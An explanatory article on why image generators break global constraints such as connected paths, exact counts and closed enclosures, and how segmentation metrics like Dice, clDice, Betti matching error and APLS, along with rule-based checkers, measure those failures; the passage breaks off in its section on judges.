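# Why generative models fail global structural constraints, and how the failure can be measured

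## What global constraints are and how image generators are trained

An image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a text prompt, an existing picture or both into a new picture. The best ones now render lighting and texture convincingly, but they are much less reliable when a prompt sets a requirement for the whole picture.

In *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the editing model Bagel on mazes eight cells wide and tested it on mazes up to sixteen cells wide. On the larger mazes, it often drew perfect stretches of path near the start and the goal but didn't join them in the middle.

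A model may also miscount. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a collection of prompts built around the failures of current generators, gives the example of a prompt for a photograph of exactly 37 red M&M sweets on a wooden table, each separate enough to count. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream both failed it.

A model may also draw a fence around a field and leave a gap in it. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) documents a similar problem. The researchers used a Google image model to redraw plain mazes as aerial photographs of hedge mazes. To rule out added openings and blocked corridors, they generated several versions of each maze and picked the correct ones by hand.

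Models that interpret images also have trouble with gaps. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from the psychologist Jean Piaget's work on children. Continuity is whether a path or surface forms an unbroken whole, and enclosure is the division between inside and outside that a closed boundary creates. In the paper's task about sheep in broken fences, the best of 13 models answered 42% of the questions correctly.

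### What a small window can show

Suppose an inspector slides a small window over a whole picture and passes or fails each view without remembering the others. A property is local if there is some rule for judging views under which a picture has the property exactly when every view passes. "Contains no red" and "every edge is sharp" are both local. A global structural constraint is a requirement for which no such rule exists.

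The 37 sweets are the clearest case. If a picture has 38 sweets, well spread out, then whatever the window shows at a given spot (bare table, a whole sweet, the edge of one) also appears at the same spot in some correct picture with 37. An inspector who passes every correct picture must therefore pass this one too. The same argument applies to "exactly one closed fence", because two closed fences side by side produce the same straight runs, corners and patches of grass as one. It also applies to whether a maze has any way through, since a hedge across the only route looks like an ordinary dead end.

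A cut in a drawn line is easier to catch. If the line may end only at the start and goal markers and may never fork, the inspector can fail any view that shows a loose end elsewhere. A line that passes every view must then run from one marker to the other, because it cannot end anywhere else. But the inspector still could not have drawn the line, because left and right turns at a junction look equally good up close, and the correct one depends on walls far outside the window. The check also doesn't work in ordinary pictures, where a loose end isn't necessarily an error because fences have gates and paths fork.

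A constraint is more global when checking it requires a larger window of the image. *Think Before You Paint* (Skierś, Grzanka and colleagues, 2026) describes Sudoku grids from image models in which each digit is legible but the grid as a whole breaks the rules. The error can be seen in a window as wide as the board but not in one a single cell wide.

### Pieces, holes and neighbouring pixels

To test such constraints with a program, one first reduces the picture to a grid of "on" pixels, which form the shape, and "off" pixels, which form the background. The next steps use terms from digital topology, a branch of mathematics that researchers in image segmentation (labelling each pixel as object or background) have taken up.

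A connected piece is a group of on pixels that are all linked through neighbouring on pixels, with no other on pixel linked to them. A hole is a region of background that the shape encloses. In a two-dimensional image, the Betti number β0 is the number of connected pieces and β1 is the number of holes. The digit 1 has β0 = 1 and β1 = 0, and the digit 8 has β0 = 1 and β1 = 2.

These counts depend on which pixels one treats as neighbours. De Benedictis, Altavilla and Del Buono (2026), in *Jordan-Segmentable Masks*, set out the usual options. Under 4-connectivity a pixel's neighbours are the pixels above, below, left and right of it. Under 8-connectivity the four diagonal pixels count too. A small grid is enough to make the two conventions disagree:

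```
. . . . .
. . # . .
. # . # .
. . # . .
. . . . .
```

| Rule for the shape | Rule for the background | Pieces | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-connectivity | 4-connectivity | 1 | 1 |
| 4-connectivity | 8-connectivity | 4 | 0 |
| 8-connectivity | 8-connectivity | 1 | 0 |
| 4-connectivity | 4-connectivity | 4 | 1 |

The bottom two rows give absurd results. With 8-connectivity for everything, the four pixels form a closed ring that encloses nothing, because the middle pixel connects diagonally to the outside. With 4-connectivity for everything, the four pixels are not connected to one another, yet they separate the middle pixel from the outside. Mathematicians call this the connectivity paradox. It is avoided by using 4-connectivity for the shape and 8-connectivity for the background, or the reverse. As De Benedictis and colleagues recount, Azriel Rosenfeld proved that a simple closed curve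 on the grid then always has exactly one inside and one outside, as the Jordan curve theorem guarantees for such curves in the ordinary plane.

The conventions in the top two rows are both legitimate, but the picture contains a ring under one and four dots under the other. Similarly, a diagonal fence one pixel thick is either whole or a row of separate dots, depending on the convention. Anyone who scores images has to pick one convention and keep to it. *Pitfalls of topology-aware image segmentation* (Berger, Lux and colleagues, 2024) lists inadequate connectivity choices among the flaws in how researchers evaluate segmentation methods.

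Betti numbers express the three failures compactly. An unbroken path, taken alone, has β0 = 1, and a cut raises it to 2. Thirty-seven sweets that do not touch give β0 = 37. A closed fence has β1 = 1, and a gap lowers it to 0. However, Betti numbers do not record location. *DTU-Net* (2022), a paper on segmenting thin curved structures, points out that an output can have the right number of components and loops and still be wrong, for example if it loses a true loop and gains a false one elsewhere.

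Betti numbers are also difficult to train on. *High-level Prior-based Loss Functions for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) notes that they are discrete and come from thresholded predictions, so a network cannot learn from them directly. A slight change in the network's weights usually leaves the count unchanged, but training needs a quantity that responds to slight changes. The usual solution is persistent homology, which tracks pieces and holes across all thresholds.

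### How training and sampling work

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) describes the basic design that most current text-to-image systems share. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. A second network, the denoiser, uses those numbers to produce the image, usually in a compressed form called a latent space rather than directly in pixels. Training teaches the denoiser to remove noise.

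In the flow-matching version, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, summarise, one training step goes as follows. Draw an image x₀ from the training set. Draw an image x₁ of pure random noise. Pick a time t between 0 and 1, and blend the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At t = 0 the blend is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is all noise. The denoiser receives the blend, the time and the prompt, and predicts the direction of travel from image to noise, x₁ − x₀, which researchers call the velocity. The loss measures how far off the prediction was:

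$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\,\big\| (x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c) \big\|^2\right]$$

Here θ stands for the denoiser's adjustable weights, v_θ for its prediction and c for the encoded prompt. N is the number of values in the image, which are pixel values in the simplest case and latent values in most large systems. The double bars with the exponent mean that each of the N differences is squared and the results are added up, and 1/N turns the sum into an average. Many papers leave out 1/N, which is a constant and does not change which weights are best. 𝔼 is an average over the random choice of image, noise and time. Training adjusts θ to make the whole expression small.

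If a single pixel's clean value is 0.8, its noise value is −0.4 and t is 0.5, the blend is 0.2 and the correct velocity is −1.2. A prediction of −1.0 would add a squared error of 0.04 to the sum for that image.

Other diffusion models predict the clean image x₀ itself. Skierś and colleagues train theirs with the squared difference between x₀ and the network's prediction of it. For the blend above, this is nearly the same as predicting the velocity. Because x₀ = x_t − t(x₁ − x₀), any velocity prediction implies a prediction of the clean image, and the squared error of that prediction is t² times the squared error of the velocity. The choice therefore changes how much weight each noise level gets, but both losses compare numbers position by position.

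To make a new picture, a procedure called the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and calls the denoiser repeatedly. After each call, it moves the whole image a small step opposite to the predicted velocity and lowers t, until t reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, takes 40 steps by default. Zhou and colleagues examined the intermediate images while a fine-tuned Bagel solved a maze. Faint traces of a route appeared across the maze in the earliest steps, wrong branches faded around the eighth, and a valid path was visible by the tenth. The route therefore took shape as a whole while the picture was still mostly noise.

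Autoregressive image models represent an image as tokens, which are codes for small patches, and predict them one after another, typically row by row from the top. They are trained to assign high probability to the correct next token, and the basic version cannot change a token once it has placed it.

### The topology of one image and of all images

Researchers use the word "topology" for two different objects, which makes the literature confusing. One is the topology of a single image, meaning the pieces and holes described above. *PFlow-T* (2026) tests this by asking a model for a digit with the same number of holes as a digit in a reference picture, then counting the holes in the result. A diffusion model that received a topological description of the target failed almost completely on digits with one or two holes, but did about as well as the paper's own method on digits with none. A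 survey, *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026), describes adding a penalty to a generator's loss to discourage images with incorrect topology.

The set of all training images has its own topology, in a much larger space where each whole picture is a single point. If photographs of cats and of lorries form two clusters with nothing in between, that set has two pieces. A continuous generator cannot split a connected input into separate pieces. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves that if such a generator starts from fewer clouds of Gaussian noise than the data has clusters, and the clusters lie far enough apart relative to the noise in the data, its outputs form the wrong number of clusters and some outputs fall where real data almost never does.

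Global structural constraints apply to individual pictures, so a generator can violate them even when it gets the clusters in its data right. For example, pictures of a single closed fence can all belong to one cluster, because sliding and stretching can take the fence from any position to any other. A model that roughly reproduces that cluster may still leave gaps in individual fences.

### Two explanations and two remedies

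There are two possible explanations for why a model trained on many images of closed fences still draws an open one. The first is objective misspecification, in which the training loss does not reward the constraint or gives it too little weight for training to enforce it. The second is capability limitation, in which the model cannot satisfy the constraint reliably with its architecture and the computation it uses per image, however it is trained.

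The training objective is a plausible cause of these failures, since no term in the loss formula refers to paths, counts or enclosure. Their absence doesn't prove this, because a model that reached the true minimum of the loss would, with accurate sampling, reproduce the distribution of its training pictures. If every fence in those pictures closed, the model's fences would close too. The loss therefore rewards the constraint indirectly, and perhaps weakly.

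*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* argues that counting stays hard at any scale because no current architecture explicitly represents a requirement such as "exactly four objects". This argument from design is not conclusive, because a network with no internal symbol for "four" might still learn to draw four objects if training pushed it to.

The remedy depends on whether the training objective or the network's capability is at fault. If the objective is at fault, the training signal has to change but the network can stay the same. Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium an extra round of training that rewards images for correct counts, colours and positions, which raised accuracy on a standard test of such prompts from 63% to 95%. If capability is at fault, a better loss only pushes the network towards something it cannot do, so it needs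 more or different computation per image. Skierś and colleagues kept the plain reconstruction loss and added a small network that reasons in a loop before each denoising step. Their model solved 71.2% of very hard Sudoku images, compared with 2.9% for a standard diffusion model.

Someone who wrongly blames the architecture may build a larger model and train it on the same loss, which is insensitive to whether the global constraint is met. Changing the loss may not help much either, if the new one is nearly as insensitive. For example, the counting reward in Liu and colleagues is one minus the relative error, so when 37 sweets are requested, a picture with 36 still earns about 97% of the full reward.

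## How segmentation research measures broken structure

The counting reward described above barely changes when one sweet out of 37 is missing. Researchers in image segmentation encountered this kind of insensitivity first. They can compare a network's output, pixel by pixel, with a correct mask in which someone has marked the pixels that belong to the object. People who use the outputs often care more about the object's connections than about its exact outline.

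Blood vessels are the usual example. The thinnest vessels in a scan may be only one pixel wide, so a single missing pixel can cut the vessel network in two. *clDice* (Shit, Paetzold and colleagues, 2020) points out that a doctor could mistake a missing stretch of brain vessel for a stroke, and that the gap could badly distort a simulation of blood flow. A vessel drawn slightly too wide or too narrow does not affect the diagnosis.

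Similar failures occur in other fields. A tree that overhangs a road can leave a gap in a map made from satellite photographs, and route-planning software cannot send anyone through the gap. In microscope images of brain tissue, membranes separate the neurons. Hu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Topology-Preserving Deep Image Segmentation*, show a case in which small breaks in the membranes merge many neurons into one. Oner, Garin and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Homology with Improved Locality Information for more Effective Delineation*, note that a model of the aortic valve that does not form a ring is biologically implausible.

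Small errors can also make counts wrong. *Efficient Betti Matching Enables Topology-Aware 3D Segmentation via Persistent Homology* (Stucki, Bürgin et al., 2024) describes networks that wrongly mark small specks in empty areas as cells. The specks cover so few pixels that they hardly affect the training loss, but each one adds a cell to the count.

### A broken ring and a thick ring

This section uses one example for all its measures. On a canvas of 100 by 100 pixels, the correct mask is a square ring with an outer side of 60 pixels and walls 2 pixels thick. It contains 60² − 56² = 464 pixels and has one piece and one hole.

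Version A has a one-pixel-wide cut through one wall, well away from the corners. The cut removes 2 pixels and eliminates the hole, because the inside now opens to the outside. Version B is one pixel thicker around its whole outer edge, which adds 244 pixels and leaves the hole intact.

The Dice score is the most common measure of overlap between a predicted mask P and a correct mask L:

$$\text{Dice}(P,L) = \frac{2\,|P \cap L|}{|P| + |L|}$$

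The vertical bars denote pixel counts. A score of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap. For A, the score is 2 × 462 / (462 + 464), or about 0.998. For B, it is 2 × 464 / (708 + 464), or about 0.79. A scores much higher even though its fence no longer encloses anything.

*SpaceNet* (Van Etten, Lindenbaum and Bacastow, 2018) makes the same comparison for a road network. A proposed map with roads of the wrong width but no breaks has an F1 score (the same as Dice for masks) of 0.82. Another map with the right widths but a gap scores 0.95, although it would be no use for planning a route.

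A common refinement allows for small shifts by counting a pixel as correct if it lies within a few pixels of a true one, but this does not solve the problem. With a tolerance of three pixels, the two road maps score 0.94 and 0.96, with the broken one still higher. With a tolerance of two pixels, rings A and B both score a perfect 1, because every missing or extra pixel lies next to a correct one.

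Dice also gives most of the weight to large objects. Shit and colleagues show two segmentations of the same brain slice with identical Dice scores. One traces a large vessel very accurately and misses the small ones, and the other finds every vessel but gets the width of the large one slightly wrong.

### Scoring the centre line

Shit and colleagues designed clDice (short for centerline Dice) to take width out of the comparison. A program first thins each mask to its skeleton, a line one pixel thick that runs along the middle of the shape. Let S_P be the skeleton of the prediction and S_L the skeleton of the correct mask. Two ratios follow:

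$$T_{\text{prec}} = \frac{|S_P \cap L|}{|S_P|}, \qquad T_{\text{sens}} = \frac{|S_L \cap P|}{|S_L|}$$

Topology precision, T_prec, is the share of the predicted centre line that lies inside the correct mask, and it falls when the prediction contains branches that should not exist. Topology sensitivity, T_sens, is the share of the correct centre line that the prediction covers, and it falls when branches are missing. clDice is the harmonic mean of the two:

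$$\text{clDice} = \frac{2\,T_{\text{prec}}\,T_{\text{sens}}}{T_{\text{prec}} + T_{\text{sens}}}$$

The thick ring B now gets the maximum clDice score of 1. The middle row of its three-pixel wall is the outer row of the correct wall, so its centre line lies entirely inside the correct mask. The correct centre line also lies entirely inside B, so both ratios are 1.

The broken ring A is a different matter. The correct centre line is about 232 pixels long, and one of those pixels falls in the cut, so T_sens is 231/232. What remains of A's centre line lies inside the correct mask, so T_prec is 1. clDice is therefore 462/463, or 0.998, which is exactly the Dice score that A already had. (A wall two pixels thick has no middle row, so the thinning program has to pick one of the two. The choice changes only the fourth decimal place.)

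clDice hardly moves because it measures length. A cut costs as much as the stretch of centre line it removes, whatever the cut disconnects. On a larger ring the same cut would cost even less.

Shit and colleagues prove that clDice guarantees correct topology when the score is exactly 1 for both the object and the background. Both masks must also be shapes that thin down to lines without knots, as vessels and roads normally do. The proof does not cover a score of 0.998, and ring A's topology is wrong.

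### Counting pieces and holes

The Betti error compares the number of pieces, |β0(P) − β0(L)|, and the number of holes, |β1(P) − β1(L)|. The correct ring has one piece and one hole. Ring A has one piece and no hole, so its error is 0 for pieces and 1 for holes. Ring B has the correct number of each, so both errors are 0. The cut that lowered Dice and clDice by 0.002 raises the Betti error for holes by 1, regardless of canvas size.

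Because a count ignores location, opposite mistakes can cancel. Version C is ring A with a five-pixel bracket added to the outside of the wall opposite the gap, so that the bracket and the wall enclose a single background pixel. It has one piece and one hole, as it should, so its Betti error is 0, but the hole is the wrong one and the ring is still open. *TMAL* (2026), a paper on segmenting thin curved structures, gives this cancellation as the reason for reading Betti error alongside clDice and a distance measure.

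Researchers reduce cancellation by computing the error on small patches and averaging the results. Oner and colleagues, for example, count loops in random 64-by-64-pixel patches. If the cut and the bracket in version C fall in different patches, their errors no longer cancel.

Patches change what the measure detects, however. A patch of 30 by 30 pixels cannot contain the ring, so the correct mask has no hole in that patch. It contains a piece of straight wall, which the cut splits in two, so the broken enclosure shows up as an error in β0. To make loops detectable within a patch, Hu and colleagues draw a frame round each patch when they compute topology for training. A wall that crosses the patch then forms loops with the frame, and cutting the wall breaks them.

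Cropping can also create errors that the full image does not contain. *ContextLoss* (Schacht, Greving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a prediction that is thicker than the correct mask but has the same topology. The edge of a patch can cut through the extra thickness and leave a fragment that counts as a separate piece.

### Persistent homology on a small map

Betti numbers need a mask of on and off pixels, but a segmentation network produces a likelihood for each pixel, a number between 0 and 1. The usual practice is to switch on every pixel at or above 0.5. Persistent homology instead records what happens at every threshold. Here is a small likelihood map for a ring, with one weak pixel on its right-hand side and one stray faint pixel further right:

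```
0.9  0.9  0.9  0.0  0.0
0.9  0.1  0.4  0.0  0.2
0.9  0.9  0.9  0.0  0.0
```

Start with a threshold above 0.9, where every pixel is off, and lower it gradually.

| Threshold | Pixels that switch on | Pieces | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The seven strong pixels, which form a C | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | The weak pixel, which closes the ring | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | The stray pixel | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | The middle pixel, which fills the hole | 2 | 0 |
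| 0.0 | All the rest, which join everything up | 1 | 0 |

The threshold at which a feature appears is its birth, and the threshold at which it vanishes is its death. The hole has birth 0.4 and death 0.1. The stray piece has birth 0.2 and death 0.0, when it merges with the ring. The main piece has birth 0.9 and never vanishes, so by convention its death is 0, the end of the range. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point whose coordinates are its birth and death. The difference between birth and death measures how strongly a feature stands out from its surroundings, and researchers generally treat features with a small difference as noise.

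At 0.5 the mask shows the same open ring whether the weak pixel is 0.4 or 0.2, but the diagram shows that the second map is further from a closed ring. In a correct mask every pixel is 0 or 1, so the hole's dot has birth 1 and death 0. Hu and colleagues compare two diagrams by pairing their dots so that the sum of squared distances is as small as possible. For the map above, the hole adds (0.4 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.37 to this sum. With the weak pixel at 0.2, it adds 0.65. The stray piece has no matching dot in the correct diagram, so it is paired with the nearest point at which birth equals death, which adds 0.02.

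This distance changes smoothly as the pixel values change, so researchers could build training losses from it.

### Checking that it is the right hole

The pairing can match unrelated features. Every feature of a black-and-white mask has birth 1 and death 0, so all the dots in the correct mask's diagram coincide, and the diagram amounts to a count, as Oner and colleagues point out. If the correct mask and the prediction each have 20 holes, the optimal pairing may link a hole in one corner to a hole in another corner.

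Stucki, Paetzold and colleagues (2022), in *Topologically faithful image segmentation via induced matching of persistence barcodes*, found that pairing by birth and death alone linked the wrong loops in more than 99% of cases on CREMI, a set of microscope images of fruit-fly brain tissue that is full of small loops.

Their alternative, Betti matching, uses location. It takes the union of the prediction and the correct mask. Each hole in either mask corresponds to a hole in the union or to none, and a predicted hole matches a correct hole only if both correspond to the same hole in the union. Pieces are matched the same way. For likelihood maps, the larger of the two values at each pixel replaces the union, and the matching runs across all thresholds. The Betti matching error is the number of unmatched holes and pieces in the two masks.

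For ring A, the correct hole has no counterpart, so the error is 1. For ring B, the error is 0. For version C, the union contains both the large hole and the tiny one, but the correct mask has only the large hole and the prediction has only the tiny one. Neither hole has a match, so the error is 2, whereas the Betti error for C was 0.

Betti error and Betti matching error can differ widely on real images. Stucki and colleagues show two predictions that both have a Dice score of 0.92 and a Betti error of 0, but one has a Betti matching error of 0 and the other has an error of 4. For their networks trained on an ordinary Dice loss, the average Betti error on aerial photographs of buildings was 163 and the average Betti matching error was 572, so more than two-thirds of the mismatched features cancelled out in the Betti error. On aerial photographs of roads, the averages were 114 and 118. A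 likely reason is that a network can easily miss one building and add a false one elsewhere, which leaves the count unchanged, whereas most of its errors on roads are breaks, which all increase the number of pieces.

Another way to account for location is to change the thresholds at which features appear. Oner and colleagues do this by adding a number to each pixel's value that depends on the pixel's position. They tested the method by adding thirty errors to correct road maps, one at a time, each either a break or a false link. The score should worsen with every error, but it improved about 40% of the time without the position term and about 20% of the time with it. A term that varies along one direction separates features only along that direction, so the measure still misses some mistakes.

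Betti matching is slow because it has to compute persistent homology for the prediction, the correct mask and their combination, and then relate the results. *Sparse cubical complexes for efficient topology-preservation in image data* (2026) notes that the running time grows with the size of the whole image, not with the amount of structure in it.

### Comparing routes

Researchers who map roads from the air often treat the result as a network of junctions and links. They can then ask how far it is from one place to another. Van Etten and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, Average Path Length Similarity (APLS), for a public competition on satellite images:

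$$\text{penalty} = \min\left(\frac{|d_{\text{pred}} - d_{\text{true}}|}{d_{\text{true}}},\ 1\right), \qquad \text{APLS} = 1 - \text{average penalty}$$

The metric averages a penalty over every pair of points in the correct network. The penalty compares the lengths of two shortest routes, one between the two points in the correct network and one between the points nearest to them in the predicted network. If the predicted network has no route, or its shortest route is at least twice as long as the correct one, the pair gets the maximum penalty of 1.

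The ring can be treated as a road 232 pixels long. In ring A, two points 40 pixels apart across the cut become 192 pixels apart, because the route must go the long way round. The difference is 3.8 times the correct length, so the penalty is capped at 1. Two points 100 pixels apart across the cut become 132 pixels apart, for a penalty of 0.32. Pairs whose shortest route avoids the cut have no penalty. The average penalty over all pairs of points is one-sixth, so APLS is about 0.83. Ring B's centre line is slightly longer than it should be, so it scores about 0.98. APLS therefore ranks the two rings correctly.

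The size of the penalty depends on what the cut disconnects. On a single straight road with no detour, a cut in the middle separates half of all pairs of points and lowers the score to 0.5. A cut one-twentieth of the way along leaves it at about 0.9. This weighting makes sense for traffic, where losing a main junction matters more than losing a cul-de-sac, but it means the score is not a count of mistakes.

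Citraro, Koziński and Fua (2019) point out in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Road Network Reconstructions* that APLS and similar measures match each route independently, so several routes in one network can correspond to the same route in the other. Suppose a prediction contains the fence twice, one ring just inside the other. Every route round the correct ring still has a counterpart of almost the right length, so APLS stays close to 1. The Betti error would detect the mistake because the prediction has two pieces and two holes. Citraro and colleagues prevent such duplicate matches by deleting each stretch of road once a route has used it.

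The scores for the three faulty rings are as follows.

| Measure | Perfect score | A: cut wall | B: thicker wall | C: cut wall and stray loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 1 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.992 |
| clDice | 1 | 0.998 | 1 | about 0.99 |
| Betti error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betti matching error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| APLS | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Only the Betti error can do without a correct mask, because it needs nothing more than the correct counts.

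### Thresholds, labels and other weak points

Stucki and colleagues compute both Betti error and Betti matching error from a thresholded prediction, so the result can depend on the threshold. The small map above has an open ring when thresholded at 0.5, a closed ring at 0.35, and a closed ring with a stray piece beside it at 0.15. A Betti error reported only at 0.5 reflects just the first of these structures.

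The connectivity convention can also decide the result. Suppose the two missing pixels in ring A do not line up:

```
# # # . # # #
# # # # . # #
```

The two ends of the wall now touch only at a corner. The Betti error is 0 if the shape uses 8-connectivity and 1 if it uses 4-connectivity. Berger and colleagues found that evaluation flaws of this kind strongly affect how segmentation methods rank.

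Ground-truth masks can be unreliable too. *TopoMortar* (2025) finds problems in two popular datasets. The original CREMI labels mark whole nerve fibres, and researchers derive the borders between them by thresholding a distance map. Raising that threshold from 3 to 4 makes the borders 33% larger and tends to remove small loops, so two groups that report Betti errors on CREMI may be comparing their results against different numbers of holes. In the Massachusetts Roads data, large white patches hide parts of about a third of the training images, but the masks still show roads in those areas.

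clDice has a problem of its own with rough edges. When a program thins a shape with a ragged outline, it tends to leave short spurs on the centre line, one for each bump. Suppose a drawing of the ring is closed and correct except for a ragged outer edge, and thinning leaves twenty spurs, each with two pixels outside the correct mask. Topology precision falls to 232/272, and clDice falls to about 0.92. The broken ring scored 0.998.

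Schacht and colleagues avoid the problem by thinning only the correct mask and measuring how much of its centre line the prediction covers, which is the same quantity as topology sensitivity. This measure detects gaps, but on its own it rewards predicting too much, since a prediction that fills the entire canvas would get a perfect score. They offer it as a complement to the other measures.

Measures based on Betti numbers don't account for width. Restoring just one of the two pixels missing from ring A returns both the Betti error and the Betti matching error to 0, although the wall is only half as thick there. *Topology-Guaranteed Image Segmentation* (Li, Tai and Liu, 2026) shows this problem in a network trained with a loss based on persistent homology. The network joined separate parts of a blood vessel in a retinal image with a line one pixel wide, which made the count correct, but a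 real vessel that narrow could hardly carry the blood.

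## Checking generated images for paths, counts and enclosure

Dice, clDice and Betti matching error compare an output with a correct mask. A picture made from a text prompt has no single correct mask, because many pictures satisfy "exactly 37 red sweets on a wooden table". An evaluator has to turn the prompt into a rule that any picture either meets or breaks, and then extract from the pixels whatever the rule refers to.

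### From a prompt to a rule

Writing a prompt's requirement as a rule often shows that the prompt was vague. Someone who asks for a closed fence has to decide whether a shut gate counts as part of the fence. The rule may also need a second condition, because "every fence is closed" is true of a picture with no fence. In *LogicVal*, Sam Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) deal with this problem in prompts such as "all blue objects are cylinders" by also requiring at least one blue object. They write each requirement in a logic programming language, and a solver checks it against a list of the objects in the picture, with their colours, shapes and positions.

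GenOlympiad has a separate evaluation program for each of its 801 prompts. One prompt is for an image of 23 dice that sum to 131. The program first runs easy checks, such as whether the top faces are clearly visible, and gives the image a zero if any of them fails. It then checks the constraint, in this case the number of dice and their sum. The strict score is the share of images that satisfy every part of the constraint, and a relaxed score gives partial credit.

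### A path

To check for a path, a program labels each pixel as wall or floor, builds a graph of which floor squares touch, and searches the graph. In the aerial hedge mazes from *Video models are in-context learners*, the hedges are dark green and the paths are light gravel, so colour does most of the labelling. Suppose the result is this small maze, with walls marked #, a start S and a goal G:

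```
# # # # # # #
# S . . # . #
# # # . # . #
# . . . . . #
# . # # # . #
# . # . . G #
# # # # # # #
```

Breadth-first search numbers S as 0, the open squares next to it as 1, the unnumbered open squares next to those as 2, and so on until it can reach no more. G gets the number 8, so a route exists and the shortest one takes eight moves. If a wall covers the fourth open square of the long middle row, the search numbers nine squares and stops without reaching G. The search moves only between floor squares that share an edge (4-connectivity), because otherwise it could pass diagonally between two wall squares that touch only at a corner.

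To check a path a model has drawn, the program runs the same search on only the squares the path covers. It must also confirm that the path crosses no wall and that the walls are unchanged, since an editing model could otherwise pass by erasing a wall.

Checking some rules takes more than one search. While designing GenOlympiad, Hu and colleagues used a prompt that asks for a maze with only three paths from start to end, each in its own colour. Breadth-first search finds a shortest route but does not show how many others exist, so a program has to list every simple path (a route that visits no square twice). *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) describes mazes whose creators ran both checks to make sure each had exactly one route.

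Labelling is the most fragile step, because one hedge pixel mislabelled as gravel can open a route that nobody looking at the picture would see. A checker can avoid this by working with cells many pixels wide or by thickening the walls slightly before it searches. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a program draws the maze from a graph, so the position of every cell is known in advance. This approach works when a model edits an existing maze, but if the model draws one from a text prompt, the corridors may not lie on any grid.

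### A count

Counting the connected pieces in the mask, β0, undercounts sweets that touch. If two pairs touch in a picture of 37 sweets, the mask has 35 pieces. A shadow across a sweet can split it into two pieces and raise the count. Evaluators therefore usually run an object detector, a network trained to draw a box around each object, and count the boxes.

Object detectors have trouble with crowded images. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared three detectors with human counts on 3,088 images from five open models. The detectors missed many densely packed objects. One of them found fewer objects in one model's images when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, whereas people found more. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) combines three detectors and gives less weight to uncertain boxes. Its comparison with human counts on 14,400 images supports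 the method only up to 50 objects.

People also miscount. In Yue and Vance's studies, two people counting the same generated crowds initially agreed on only 50–82% of pictures, so a third person settled the disagreements.

By these human counts, the five models drew exactly the requested number in 0–21% of images when the prompt asked for 12 to 30 objects. Rates this low do not show whether the requested number has a loose effect on the count or none at all. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was exact in 4% of images, and a simulated estimator that follows the request with large random errors was exact in 5–7%. To separate the two cases, Yue and Vance changed only the number in the prompt and kept the starting noise fixed. For requests between 12 and 25, among pairs of images whose counts differed, the larger request gave more objects in 57% of pairs for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 78% for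 Qwen-Image. If the number had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

A pass rate also depends on how success is defined. Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, generated four images per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any image was right. Almost all of their 15 models scored below 10% on requests for 11 to 15 objects. If the four images succeed independently and all prompts are equally hard, a best-of-4 pass rate of 10% corresponds to about 2.6% for a single image.

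### Enclosure

A program can test enclosure with a flood fill. It labels the fence pixels, marks a background pixel at the edge of the picture, and keeps marking the background pixels next to marked ones until there are none left to mark. Any background pixel still unmarked lies inside a closed boundary. On the earlier 100-by-100 canvas with the intact ring, the fill marks the 6,400 pixels outside the ring and leaves the 3,136 inside unmarked. With the two-pixel cut in ring A, the fill runs through the gap and marks all 9,538 background pixels.

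Flood fill can also test whether a particular object is inside the fence, which a count of holes cannot do. Version C, the cut ring with a stray loop, had a Betti error of 0 even though the ring is open. If the prompt asks for a sheep inside the fence, the program treats the sheep as open ground and checks whether the fill reaches it. In version C it does, so the picture fails.

A single mislabelled fence pixel can let the fill leak in. One remedy is to repeat the fill with the fence thickened by one pixel, then two, and so on. A gap that disappears after one step may be a labelling error, and a gap that survives ten is real. The evaluator has to decide in advance how much thickening to allow, because otherwise it is easy to choose an amount that gives the desired result. GenOlympiad similarly instructed the AI agents that wrote its evaluation programs never to change a threshold because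 of a score.

Flood fill suits outlines seen from above. In a photograph taken at ground level, the fill would pass between the rails of an intact fence, so the program would first have to find where the fence meets the ground. If the fence runs out of the frame, no one can tell from the image whether it is closed, so the prompt has to ask for the whole fence to be in frame.

### Three kinds of judge

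A rule-based checker extracts structure from an image and tests the constraint exactly, without asking a model for its opinion. The maze experiments of Zhou and colleagues use one. Their benchmark, AMAZE, consists of computer-generated puzzles with known solutions. Let G be the cells on the correct route and D the cells that the model drew on:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{violation} = \frac{|D \setminus G|}{|D|}$$

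$$\text{pass} = \max(0,\ \text{coverage} - \text{violation})$$

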